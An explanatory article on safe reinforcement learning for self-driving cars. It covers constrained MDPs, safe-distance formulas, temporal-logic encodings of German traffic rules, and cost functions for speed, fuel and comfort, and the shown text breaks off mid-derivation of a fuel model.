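# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: encoding and combining traffic rules, speed limits, fuel use and collision avoidance

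## What a constrained driving policy is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behavior to get higher scores. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the program must meet while increasing its score. For a self-driving car, these include obeying traffic laws and the speed limit, keeping a safe distance from other vehicles and, for most owners, keeping fuel costs reasonable.

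The requirements need separate attention because training improves only what the score measures. If the score rewards only progress, the trained car will tailgate and speed wherever that gains ground. Engineers therefore have to turn each requirement into numbers, choose where it takes effect, and find one driving program that satisfies them all. Combining the requirements is the harder part. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that training against several constraints is more difficult than training against one, and that many existing methods handle only one.

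### Learning to drive by trial and error

At each short time step, the program observes the state $s_t$, such as its own speed and lane and the positions of nearby vehicles, and picks an action $a_t$, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The traffic then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the program receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. The policy $\pi$ is the function that maps observations to actions, and in most current work it is a neural network. The car it controls is called the ego vehicle. Other road users are usually treated as part of the environment, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

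Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

The sum adds up the rewards of a whole drive. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to rewards further in the future. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages over many drives, because the traffic differs each time and the policy may choose actions partly at random.

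The driving simulator in *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), built for this kind of research, uses such a reward. The policy receives 240 distance readings that reach 50 m in every direction, the car's own speed, heading and steering, and the direction of the next checkpoints. It controls steering, acceleration and braking. At each step it earns the distance gained along the lane, plus 0.1 times its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. It gets +10 for arriving. If it crashes or leaves the road, it gets −5 and the drive ends.

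The crash penalty equals the reward for five metres of progress. The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of all the reward the car could still have collected. The formula also has no term for a speed limit or fuel, and its speed term rises up to the car's top speed. Li, Peng and colleagues deliberately kept the reward simple and left more careful design to later work, but traffic rules have to be added, in the reward or elsewhere, if the car is to obey them.

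Most algorithms in this field are actor-critic algorithms, which train two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return expected from a given state, and training shifts the actor towards actions that do better than this estimate. Li, Jin and colleagues found that two algorithms of this type dominate recent driving research. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is popular because its updates are stable and it is simple to implement. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from less driving because it can reuse old experience. The alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation learning, which copies recorded human drivers. Because reinforcement learning optimises long-run results, it can in principle outdo human drivers, but it can also find manoeuvres that no careful human would try.

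### The running example: overtaking a truck

The rest of the discussion uses one scene. The ego vehicle is driving in the right-hand lane of a motorway at the speed limit of 30 m/s (108 km/h), and a truck ahead of it is doing 22 m/s (79 km/h). These are ordinary speeds. German law limits trucks over 3.5 tonnes to 80 km/h on motorways, according to the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2022). Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) filmed motorways around Cologne from drones for *The highD Dataset* and found typical speeds of 80 km/h for trucks and 120 km/h for cars.

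The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second, so an 80 m gap closes in ten seconds. The car can brake to 22 m/s and follow the truck, which adds about two minutes over ten kilometres, or it can overtake. If it pulls out 80 m behind the truck and pulls back in 60 m ahead, it has to gain 160 m, including 20 m for the length of the two vehicles. At 8 m/s that takes 20 seconds and 600 m of road. Speeding up to 35 m/s would cut the time in the left-hand lane to about 12 seconds, but the car is already at the speed limit.

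Four requirements apply throughout. The ego vehicle must keep a safe distance, meaning a gap that lets it stop without a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes fully. It must stay under the speed limit and return to the right-hand lane after overtaking, and it should save fuel. Its passengers would also like a smooth ride.

### Adding costs and limits

The standard way to write this down is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. It keeps the reward and adds further numbers, the costs, each of which measures how far the car breaks one requirement at a given step. Every cost has its own limit. In the form given by Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, the problem with $m$ costs is

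$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,c^{(i)}_0 + \gamma\, c^{(i)}_1 + \gamma^2 c^{(i)}_2 + \cdots\right] \le d_i \quad \text{for each } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } m$$

Here $c^{(i)}_t$ is the $i$-th cost at step $t$, and $d_i$ is the cost limit for that requirement. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) points out that a cost can be a physical quantity or a yes-or-no value. For the truck scene, $c^{(1)}$ could be 1 at every step when the gap is too short and 0 otherwise, $c^{(2)}$ could be the speed above the limit in metres per second, $c^{(3)}$ could be 1 at every step when the car is in the left-hand lane unnecessarily and 0 otherwise, and $c^{(4)}$ could be the fuel burnt in that step.

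*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) covers nearly the same manoeuvre but combines safety violations, such as collisions and lane departures, into one cost. Efficiency and comfort are in the reward. Because a single budget covers all the violations, a policy can stay within it with either many lane departures or a few collisions.

The policies that respect every limit form the feasible set. Each additional constraint can only shrink this set. If no policy is left, the constraints are infeasible. Kushwaha and colleagues, like most of the theory, assume that this does not happen. On the road it can happen, at least briefly. When another car cuts in ten metres ahead of the ego vehicle, no steering or braking restores the safe distance at once. Extreme caution does not satisfy every constraint either. A car that crawls along the hard shoulder keeps its distance and saves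 fuel, but German traffic regulations (official text at Gesetze im Internet) forbid driving so slowly without good reason that the car impedes traffic.

The limits apply to averages, so a policy can meet them even if individual drives exceed them. Suppose that following the truck burns 0.5 litres over some stretch, overtaking burns 0.7, and the limit on expected fuel is 0.6. If overtaking earns more reward, the best policy chooses at random, overtaking in half of all drives and following in the other half. Average fuel use is then exactly 0.6 litres, but half of all drives use more than that. Altman proved that an optimal policy for a finite CMDP may have to choose at random.

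*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of this. A program can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right and stop. Under a limit $c$ on expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For $c = 5$, this probability is 5/6 and average damage is 5, but one run in six has no damage and about 13% of runs have more than ten units. A policy that goes left exactly five times earns the same average reward and never exceeds five units of damage. This variation between runs hardly matters for fuel use, but it matters a great deal for collisions.

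### Four kinds of requirement

Avoiding a collision is a requirement that must hold at every moment. The matching mathematical form is a step-by-step constraint. In the notation of Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it reads

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\,c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi_h\,\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } h$$

with a threshold $\xi_h$ that can change from step to step. Wachi and colleagues mention a speed limit that changes during the drive as a natural use. The speed limit in the truck scene therefore belongs here too, at least as the law has it: 20 seconds at 35 m/s are an offence however slowly the car drove before.

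A limit on expected total cost is a poor substitute for a limit on the probability that a drive contains any unsafe step. In MetaDrive's safety benchmark, the car drives on after a collision, each step in collision costs 1, and the cost limit is also 1, so a policy can average one step in collision per drive and still meet the limit. Lowering the limit helps, because the probability that a drive contains any unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of such steps. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most one drive in a hundred contains an unsafe step. But a policy can achieve that probability and still exceed the cost limit. If it collides in one drive in a hundred and stays in contact for ten steps each time, its expected cost is 0.1, ten times the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a well-chosen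 cost can make a cumulative limit imply a limit on probability, though the two are not equivalent.

Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at the end of the 20-second overtaking manoeuvre counts only 13% as much as one at the start.

Keeping right is different, because whether the car is breaking the rule depends on the situation and on what came before. *§ 5 StVO 2013*, the official text of the German overtaking rule on Gesetze im Internet, requires a driver who overtakes to move back to the right as soon as possible. A snapshot of a car in the left-hand lane is not enough to tell whether it is breaking this rule, since it may still be passing a truck, or it may have passed the truck half a minute ago and have an empty lane beside it. In a Markov decision process, however, rewards and costs depend only on the present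 state and action, so the designer has to add the missing history to the state, for example with a marker that switches on when the car passes the truck and off when it returns to the right. The designer also has to define "as soon as possible", and a fixed number of seconds would be wrong if a second truck were driving just ahead of the first. *Brain-SAD* (2026), a driving study, similarly criticizes current methods because their costs follow static rules when they should change with the traffic situation.

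A limit on the summed cost suits fuel use, because a burst of acceleration is acceptable if the trip's total stays within budget. This cost should not be discounted, since a litre burnt in the last kilometre counts as much as one burnt in the first, and some formulations therefore give the cost its own discount factor. Limiting the average total across drives is enough for a fleet operator with a monthly fuel bill, but a car that must reach the next filling station needs a stricter constraint that keeps every drive within budget, which Wachi and colleagues list as a separate formulation.

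Comfort is a preference. Less jerking is better, but no particular amount is forbidden, and a hard stop is right if a child runs into the road. Preferences usually go into the reward, where they are weighed against progress. Comfort can also be made a constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a cap on how much discomfort varies between drives.

Designers make these assignments differently. The driving benchmark nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* by Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), multiplies a car's score by 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on collisions for which it is at fault. The speed limit is closer to a preference than to a law in this benchmark, because compliance is only one of four terms in a weighted average, with a weight of 4 out of 16. A car that speeds throughout can therefore keep three quarters of its score.

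### Where a requirement can act

A requirement can be enforced in three ways. The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. The designer can also set a limit $d_i$ on each expected total cost, and the training procedure then adjusts a weight on that cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, until the total is within the limit. The third way is an action filter, which checks the policy's actions while the car is driving and replaces or forbids unsafe ones before they reach the car. *Brain-SAD* describes the common version, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one.

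Keeping right fits none of these methods neatly, even if the filter seems to suit the safe distance, the training limit fuel use, and the reward comfort. A filter that looks one step ahead has no good moment to force the car back into the right-hand lane. A limit on the average would let prompt returns on some trips offset a long stay in the left-hand lane on another.

### Simulators and recordings

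Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and errors at 30 m/s are dangerous, so nearly all training happens in simulation. The studies in later sections rely mainly on five resources.

- SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator that the German Aerospace Center began in 2001; it models each vehicle individually across large road networks and, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *About Eclipse SUMO*, calculates emissions as well.
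- CARLA, by Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, renders city streets with configurable sensors and weather, and its makers used it from the start to test a driver trained by reinforcement learning.
- MetaDrive gives up photorealistic images for speed, at up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary computer, and generates an unlimited supply of road maps.
- nuPlan combines 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore with a simulator in which the tested car can depart from the recording and other vehicles can react to it.
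- highD contains the paths of 110,000 vehicles, from 16.5 hours of drone video at six motorway sites.

Each has gaps that bear on the requirements above. The highD drones covered about 420 m of road, which a car at 30 m/s crosses in 14 seconds. The overtaking manoeuvre in the example needs 600 m, so the recordings can show a car pulling out or pulling back in, but not a whole manoeuvre of that length. They are also weak evidence of how promptly people return to the right. The nuPlan recordings leave out night and heavy rain. Success in simulation does not automatically carry over to real traffic. When Li, Peng and colleagues trained policies on more and more computer-generated maps, the policies did better on new generated maps but no better on scenes from real traffic. Mixing real scenes into the training set did help.

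## Writing traffic rules so that a program can check them

A training program can penalize a short gap only if it can calculate from positions and speeds that the gap is too short. Section 4(1) of the German traffic regulations (StVO) requires the gap to be "generally" large enough for a driver to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes suddenly, but it doesn't specify a distance. Whoever programs the rule has to decide what "generally" covers and choose values for how hard each vehicle can brake and how quickly the driver reacts.

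Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, divide the work into four steps. They first collect the relevant regulations, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They use these to write a precise sentence in ordinary language, which lawyers can check before it is translated into logic. They then list the predicates (yes-or-no statements about the scene) that the sentence needs, and finally join them into a formula. They point out that the law is vague because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. A self-driving car records the traffic around it, so a more precise rule makes sense for it.

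The rule for following distance relies mainly on three predicates. *In same lane* is true if the two vehicles share at least one lane. *In front of* is true if the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. *Keeps safe distance* compares the gap with a calculated minimum.

### Calculating the safe distance

The calculation compares the points at which the two vehicles would come to a stop. A vehicle at speed $v$ that brakes with constant deceleration $a$ travels another $v^2/(2a)$. The ego vehicle also keeps its speed during its reaction time $t_r$. The gap has to make up the difference:

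$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_{\text{ego}}\, t_r + \frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2}{2\,a_{\text{ego}}} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,a_{\text{lead}}}$$

In the truck scene, the car travels at 30 m/s and the truck at 22 m/s. If the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and the truck brakes at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 15 + 75 − 30.25, or about 60 m. If the car starts to pull out 80 m behind the truck, it has 2.5 seconds to leave the right-hand lane completely, because *in same lane* stays true as long as any part of the car is in that lane. If the car slows to the truck's speed instead, the safe distance falls to 21 m.

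The result depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Reaction time | Car brakes at | Truck brakes at | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 50 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 41 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 97 m |
| 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 31 m |

The last row uses the values with which Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules. With these values, the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the one behind, which is the cautious choice. But 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle is close to the limit of good tyres on dry asphalt. On a wet road the same car would need two or three times the distance.

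If the vehicle ahead brakes much more weakly than the ego car, the formula can give too small a distance, because the two can touch while both are still moving. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the truck ahead at 4 m/s², the formula gives 11 m. But the gap shrinks by 4.5 m during the reaction time and by another 12.5 m before the car has slowed to the truck's speed, so the car needs 17 m. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) treat this case separately in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, and also check the distance to vehicles behind when the car changes lanes. The German distance rule, as Maierhofer and colleagues formalized it, covers only vehicles ahead, so the car could overtake the truck and pull back in five metres in front of it without breaking the rule.

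Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, has a more cautious version. It assumes that the rear car may still be accelerating during its response time $\rho$, at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$, and then brakes at no less than an agreed rate $b_{\text{ego}}$. The vehicle ahead brakes at up to $b_{\text{lead}}$:

$$d_{\text{RSS}} = v_{\text{ego}}\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_{\text{ego}} + a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\text{ego}}} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}$$

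If the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and the other values stay as in the first row, the distance rises from 60 to 65 m. The agreed braking rate can be gentler than full braking, and at 4 m/s² the distance is 105 m. Once the gap is too short, RSS also requires the rear car to brake at the agreed rate or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) bases its formulas for motorway hazards, such as another car cutting in, on the RSS distance.

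### The distance rule and its exception

Predicates describe a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators that connect moments:

- $G$, "always": the statement holds at every moment.
- $F$, "eventually": it holds at some moment from now on.
- $U$, "until": one statement holds until another becomes true.
- $P$, "previously": it held one time step ago.
- $O$, "once": it held at some moment in the past.

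A subscript limits an operator to a stretch of time, so $O_{[0,3]}$ means "at some moment in the last three seconds". With these operators, Maierhofer and colleagues write the distance rule, which they call R_G1, as

$$G\big(\text{in same lane} \land \text{in front of} \land \neg\, O_{[0,t_c]}(\text{cut in} \land P\,\neg\,\text{cut in}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{keeps safe distance}\big)$$

Here $\land$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not" and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". The exception uses the predicate *cut in*, which is true while the other vehicle straddles the ego vehicle's lane and another lane, and is heading towards the ego vehicle's lane. The combination "cut in now, but not one step ago" is true only when the manoeuvre starts. For $t_c$ = 3 seconds after that moment, the left-hand side of the implication is false, so the rule places no requirement on the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle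 itself changes lanes into a short gap, *cut in* is false and the exception does not apply.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) also puts exceptions into the condition of a rule. This keeps formulas readable, but it switches the rule off completely when an exception applies. During the three seconds after a car cuts in, the ego vehicle could even accelerate towards it without violating R_G1, whereas RSS would require the ego vehicle to brake.

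A monitor is a program that evaluates such a formula while the car drives or on a recording. Suppose that a car doing 25 m/s cuts in ten metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which is doing 30 m/s and immediately brakes at 3 m/s². With the braking values from the truck scene, the monitor works with these numbers:

| Time since cut-in began | Ego speed | Gap | Safe distance | Gap minus safe distance | R_G1 |
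|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 10.0 m | 50.9 m | −40.9 m | true (exception) |
| 1 s | 27 m/s | 6.5 m | 35.2 m | −28.7 m | true (exception) |
| 2 s | 24 m/s | 6.0 m | 20.9 m | −14.9 m | true (exception) |
| 3 s | 21 m/s | 8.5 m | 8.2 m | +0.3 m | true |

The ego vehicle recovers just in time. If it had braked at only 2 m/s², it would be 4 m behind the other car after three seconds but would need a gap of 21 m, so it would break the rule as soon as the exception ended.

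"Once" and "previously" refer to the past, so the monitor can evaluate a rule at every step. It only has to store when the last cut-in began. "Eventually" refers to the future, which delays the result. For example, a rule could require that whenever the right-hand lane is free, the car returns to it within $T$ seconds, but the monitor would then need $T$ seconds to check this. The backward-looking version forbids the car from having spent all of the last $T$ seconds in the left-hand lane beside a free right-hand lane, which a monitor can check immediately. Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff use past operators to write the German traffic rules on which they train a driving policy in *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*.

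### The braking rule and the speed rule

Wang and colleagues used two more rules from the German set. R_G2 forbids abrupt braking without need:

$$\text{brakes abruptly} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{necessary to brake}$$

Braking counts as abrupt if it is harder than 2 m/s². It counts as necessary if there is a vehicle ahead and the ego vehicle is either already closer than the safe distance or not braking much harder than that vehicle. In the cut-in example, the ego vehicle is closer than the safe distance, so R_G2 permits the 3 m/s² braking that R_G1 requires. Behind the truck, the car can satisfy both rules without any exception if it reacts early enough. If it starts to brake at 2 m/s² when the gap is 60 m, it matches the truck's speed after four seconds. The gap is then 44 m, and the safe distance is only 21 m.

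R_G3 combines four speed limits, and the car must obey all of them at once:

- The lane limit is the lowest posted limit on any stretch of lane that the car occupies.
- The vehicle-type limit is, for example, 80 km/h for trucks.
- The braking limit ensures that the car can slow down for a lower limit ahead without braking abruptly. To get from 30 m/s to 80 km/h at 2 m/s², it has to start about 100 m before the sign.
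- The field-of-view limit ensures that the car can stop within the distance it can see. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a view of 200 m allows 46 m/s, but fog that cuts the view to 50 m allows less than 22 m/s.

Maierhofer's and Wang's groups both fixed the field-of-view limit at 50 m/s (180 km/h) in their experiments. This limit never restricts a car that obeys a posted limit of 30 m/s, and it does not change with the weather.

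### Robustness: how well a rule holds

A true-or-false verdict treats a gap that is one metre too short like a gap that is 40 metres too short. Robustness replaces the verdict with a signed number, which is positive if the rule holds and negative if it fails. For a comparison, the number is the margin, such as the gap minus the safe distance in the table above. The standard definitions then build up the value of a whole formula:

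- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of minus A and B.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" and "once" take the largest.

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) use robustness as the training reward in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that yes-or-no verdicts cannot express degrees of compliance or allow reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle.

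Robustness values are hard to combine because "and" takes the lowest one, even when one rule is measured in metres and another in metres per second. Suppose the car's gap is 10 m too short and its speed is 3 m/s too high. The combined robustness is −10, from the gap, and slowing to the speed limit does not change it unless the gap also improves. If the designer measures speed in km/h instead, the combined robustness is −10.8, from the speed. The designer therefore has to put the rules on a common scale, and the choice of scale determines which violation the policy works on first.

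Robustness also measures compliance only at the present moment, which may be too late to prevent a violation. Huang and colleagues add a rule that the car must be in the rightmost lane where a sign forbids overtaking, and their car detects the sign from 100 m away. At 30 m/s it reaches the sign in 3.3 seconds, but overtaking the truck takes 20 seconds. A monitor that checks only the present would report full compliance until the car passed the sign in the left-hand lane. Huang and colleagues therefore train a network to predict future robustness from the current scene.

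### What gets lost in translation

The formula for R_G2 replaces the word "necessary" with a test on the vehicles ahead. In the version by Maierhofer and colleagues, a car that brakes hard for a deer or fallen cargo on an otherwise empty road counts as braking unnecessarily, because neither is a vehicle. A court would consider that braking necessary. The designer can add a predicate for obstacles, but then has to decide which obstacles justify hard braking. A plastic bag, for example, probably does not.

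A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles vague words differently. For "generally" in the distance rule, it sets one condition under which the rule is certainly satisfied and another under which it is certainly violated. A violation is certain only if, among other things, neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s. Cases that meet neither condition are left undecided. This approach is closer to the law, but a training program still needs a number for them.

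Other rules depend on what another driver is about to do. Rule R_I5 in the German set forbids the ego vehicle from moving into the rightmost lane if a vehicle ahead is about to join from a slip road. The formula uses the "eventually" operator to state that the other vehicle is on the slip road now and will be on the motorway later. A monitor can check this directly in a recording, but during driving the car has to predict whether the other vehicle will join, and a wrong prediction makes the verdict wrong.

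Exceptions add further thresholds. A car may not normally go faster than the traffic to its left, but it may go slightly faster if that traffic is congested, moving slowly or in a queue. Maierhofer and colleagues had to quantify all these terms. They defined "slightly" as less than 20 km/h, and congestion as at least three vehicles ahead at no more than 10 km/h. Their formulas draw on court decisions and a legal commentary, but they list these values, along with the reaction time, the braking rates and the three seconds after a cut-in, as "user-defined parameters". In practice the engineers choose them, and the table of safe distances shows how much the choice matters, since 31 m and 60 m are both readings of the same legal paragraph.

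Developers also have to formalize the rules again for each country. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use German law as their example and argue that national rules have to be made concrete before a machine can apply them. Limits can also differ between cities, and revised laws take effect on fixed dates.

Human drivers often don't comply with the formulas. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from the highD motorway recordings, each over several seconds. Only 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits, and 37% obeyed all eight rules tested. Many vehicles failed the distance rule even though the test assumed very strong brakes and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The recordings don't show whether a third of drivers follow illegally closely or the formula is stricter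 than a court would be.

### Inferring constraints from recorded driving

Instead of writing every rule by hand, engineers can try to infer constraints from what people do. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, take drone recordings and look at how each vehicle's position, speed and surroundings change from one moment to the next. They fit a function $\phi$ that is low for changes that are common in the recordings and high for rare ones:

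$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) \propto \exp\left(-\phi(s_t, s_{t+1})\right)$$

The inferred constraint is that $\phi$ stays below 0.05. A planner then looks for a route that meets this constraint and several hand-written ones, such as a top speed and a minimum gap of 10 m. The method is meant for habits that are hard to describe, such as how cautiously people approach a junction.

Geng and colleagues trained the planner on an urban intersection and tested it without retraining on a roundabout and on the highD motorway data. It never broke the inferred constraint on either. However, the constraint was easy to meet. The three comparison methods broke it in at most 0.08% of cases on the intersection recordings, so the planner's result is weaker evidence than it seems. The hand-written collision constraint was harder to meet, and the planner violated it at a rate of 4.6% on the motorway and 4.7% at the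 roundabout.

Constraints inferred from recordings can also reproduce drivers' violations. On highD, more than a third of drivers follow more closely than R_G1 allows, so a constraint inferred from them would permit tailgating. Inference therefore suits comfort and courtesy better than the safe distance or the speed limit, for which the law sets a standard that many drivers don't meet.

### Translating the law with language models

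Large language models can read the legal text itself, which would remove much of the manual work. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. A model first has to find the provisions that apply to a scene. Without trained prompts, the small model in the study found 96% of the scene features that a provision referred to, but about four in five of the features it listed were wrong. With a short prompt trained for each of 227 scene features, 76% of the listed features were right, and the share of relevant features it found stayed nearly the same.

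The model then listed what the car must and must not do. Jian and colleagues scored how much the list's wording overlapped with that of a handwritten list, from 0 to 1. Their method reached 0.73 for obligations and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. Word overlap is a loose measure, since dropping a single "not" barely changes it. In a field test of 20 automated driving systems, a monitor built on this method flagged 85% of them for illegally crossing or straddling lane markings, and experts confirmed its findings.

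*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) used four generators, built from two language models, to translate 108 sections of Virginia's driving code into temporal logic. The sections average 273 words each. All four generators produced formulas with the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% of short robot instructions of about nine words. Legal text is evidently much harder to translate consistently than the examples researchers usually use to test translation.

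Their system uses the disagreement between formulas to correct them. It converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts or rejects a sequence of events, and finds sequences that one formula accepts and another rejects. A language model judges whether the law allows each sequence, and the generators revise their formulas. Judging one concrete case at a time is easier than writing a formula. The process settled on formulas for 107 sections, but one formula was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human reviewers looked at one short sequence that the formula forbids, and in 89 cases they agreed that the law forbids it too. This kind of check can expose errors, but a formula that passes may still miss other violations or forbid something legal.

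*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to translate 20 German rules, which courts had derived from the solid white line, into the logic programming language Prolog. The model first identified who does what under which conditions, then described the scene with its unstated background, and only then wrote the rule in Prolog. It got 15 rules right, compared with 12 when it translated directly from examples, a small difference for a set of 20. Every method failed on the rule that a driver must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line.

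Prolog has no built-in temporal operators, and the model tended to turn instructions such as waiting for a green light into permanent prohibitions. A target language with temporal operators would fix that, but it would not supply the missing numbers. The model translated a safe distance as a predicate named *safe_distance* without specifying how many metres it requires. Zin and colleagues conclude that a model cannot supply such values from the legal text alone, so someone still has to choose the reaction time and the braking rates.

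## Measuring speed, fuel use and comfort as costs

A speed limit separates legal from illegal driving, but a training program also needs to know how much worse 45 m/s is than 33 m/s when the limit is 30. Designers have several cost functions to choose from. In these, $v$ is the car's speed and $L$ is the lowest limit that applies at that moment:

- A yes-or-no cost is 1 at every step above the limit and 0 otherwise. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses it for speed limits.
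- An excess cost is $\max(0, v-L)$, so it grows steadily with the violation.
- A squared relative cost is $\left((v-L)/L\right)^2$ above the limit. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, use it to train a car that follows others on a motorway.
- A tolerance band delays the cost. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, a simulator where cars learn among copies of themselves, apply a fixed penalty only above $L$ + 2 m/s.

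With a limit of 30 m/s, one step costs:

| Speed | Yes-or-no | Excess | Squared relative | 2 m/s band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5 m/s | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 33 m/s | 1 | 3 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 35 m/s | 1 | 5 | 0.028 | 1 |
| 45 m/s | 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 1 |

The squared form gives a cost of 0.25 at 50% over the limit but only 0.01 at 10% over, so slight speeding is barely penalized. If the reward for progress is $v/L$ and the penalty is $w$ times this cost, the best speed exceeds the limit by a fraction $1/(2w)$, which is 50% with $w = 1$ and still 5% with $w = 10$. If the penalty is instead proportional to the relative excess, the best speed is the limit itself for any weight above 1.

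The yes-or-no cost has the opposite fault, because it counts only the time spent speeding. To gain 160 m on the truck, the car needs 14.5 seconds at 33 m/s but only 7 seconds at 45 m/s. The yes-or-no cost is lower at 45 m/s, so a policy that speeds at all can reduce this cost by speeding more. The excess cost, summed over time, is the extra distance the car covers by exceeding the limit, which is 44 m at 33 m/s and 104 m at 45 m/s.

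A tolerance band keeps small control errors from counting as offences, but it gives the policy no incentive to stay below the real limit. The penalty in Pictura averages 0.5 per step, compared with a reward of 0.00025 for moving, so the effective limit is $L$ + 2 m/s, which is 7% too fast on the motorway and 24% too fast in a 30 km/h zone. A designer who wants the band only to absorb errors can lower $L$ by 2 m/s. The excess cost is the best default of the four for a legal limit.

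### Driving too slowly

None of these costs discourages driving very slowly, so the car also needs a cost for low speed. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) uses the average speed of surrounding traffic as the target speed. The car earns 0.1 when it is close to that average and loses 0.5 when it is much faster or slower. If the surrounding traffic is speeding, the car earns the bonus by speeding too.

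A fixed minimum speed also causes problems in slow traffic. With a minimum of 25 m/s, following the truck at 22 m/s would be a violation, even with no room to overtake. One solution is to set the cost to $\max(0, v_{\min}-v)$, where $v_{\min}$ is 80% of the speed limit or the speed of the vehicle ahead, whichever is lower. The cost is then zero when following the truck or standing in a queue. Red lights need a separate exception. *PriEco-DRL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained electric buses, penalizes a stop away from a bus stop by 5 points but exempts stops for congestion and red lights.

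### From speed to fuel

A simulator can calculate fuel use at each step from speed and acceleration. Kumar and colleagues use a model from Virginia Tech, which starts with the forces that resist the car. With speed in m/s, these are

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, C_D C_h A\, v^2 + m g\, C_r\,(c_1 v + c_2) + m g\, G$$

The first term is air drag, which depends on the air density $\rho$, the car's shape $C_D$, the altitude correction $C_h$ and the frontal area $A$. The second is the rolling resistance of the tyres, and the third is the pull of a slope $G$. The engine has to overcome these forces and accelerate the mass $m$, which takes a power in kilowatts of

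$$P = \max\left(0,\; \frac{(R + 1.04\, m a)\, v}{1000\,\eta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the share of power that reaches the wheels. A fitted curve then gives the fuel rate in litres per second:

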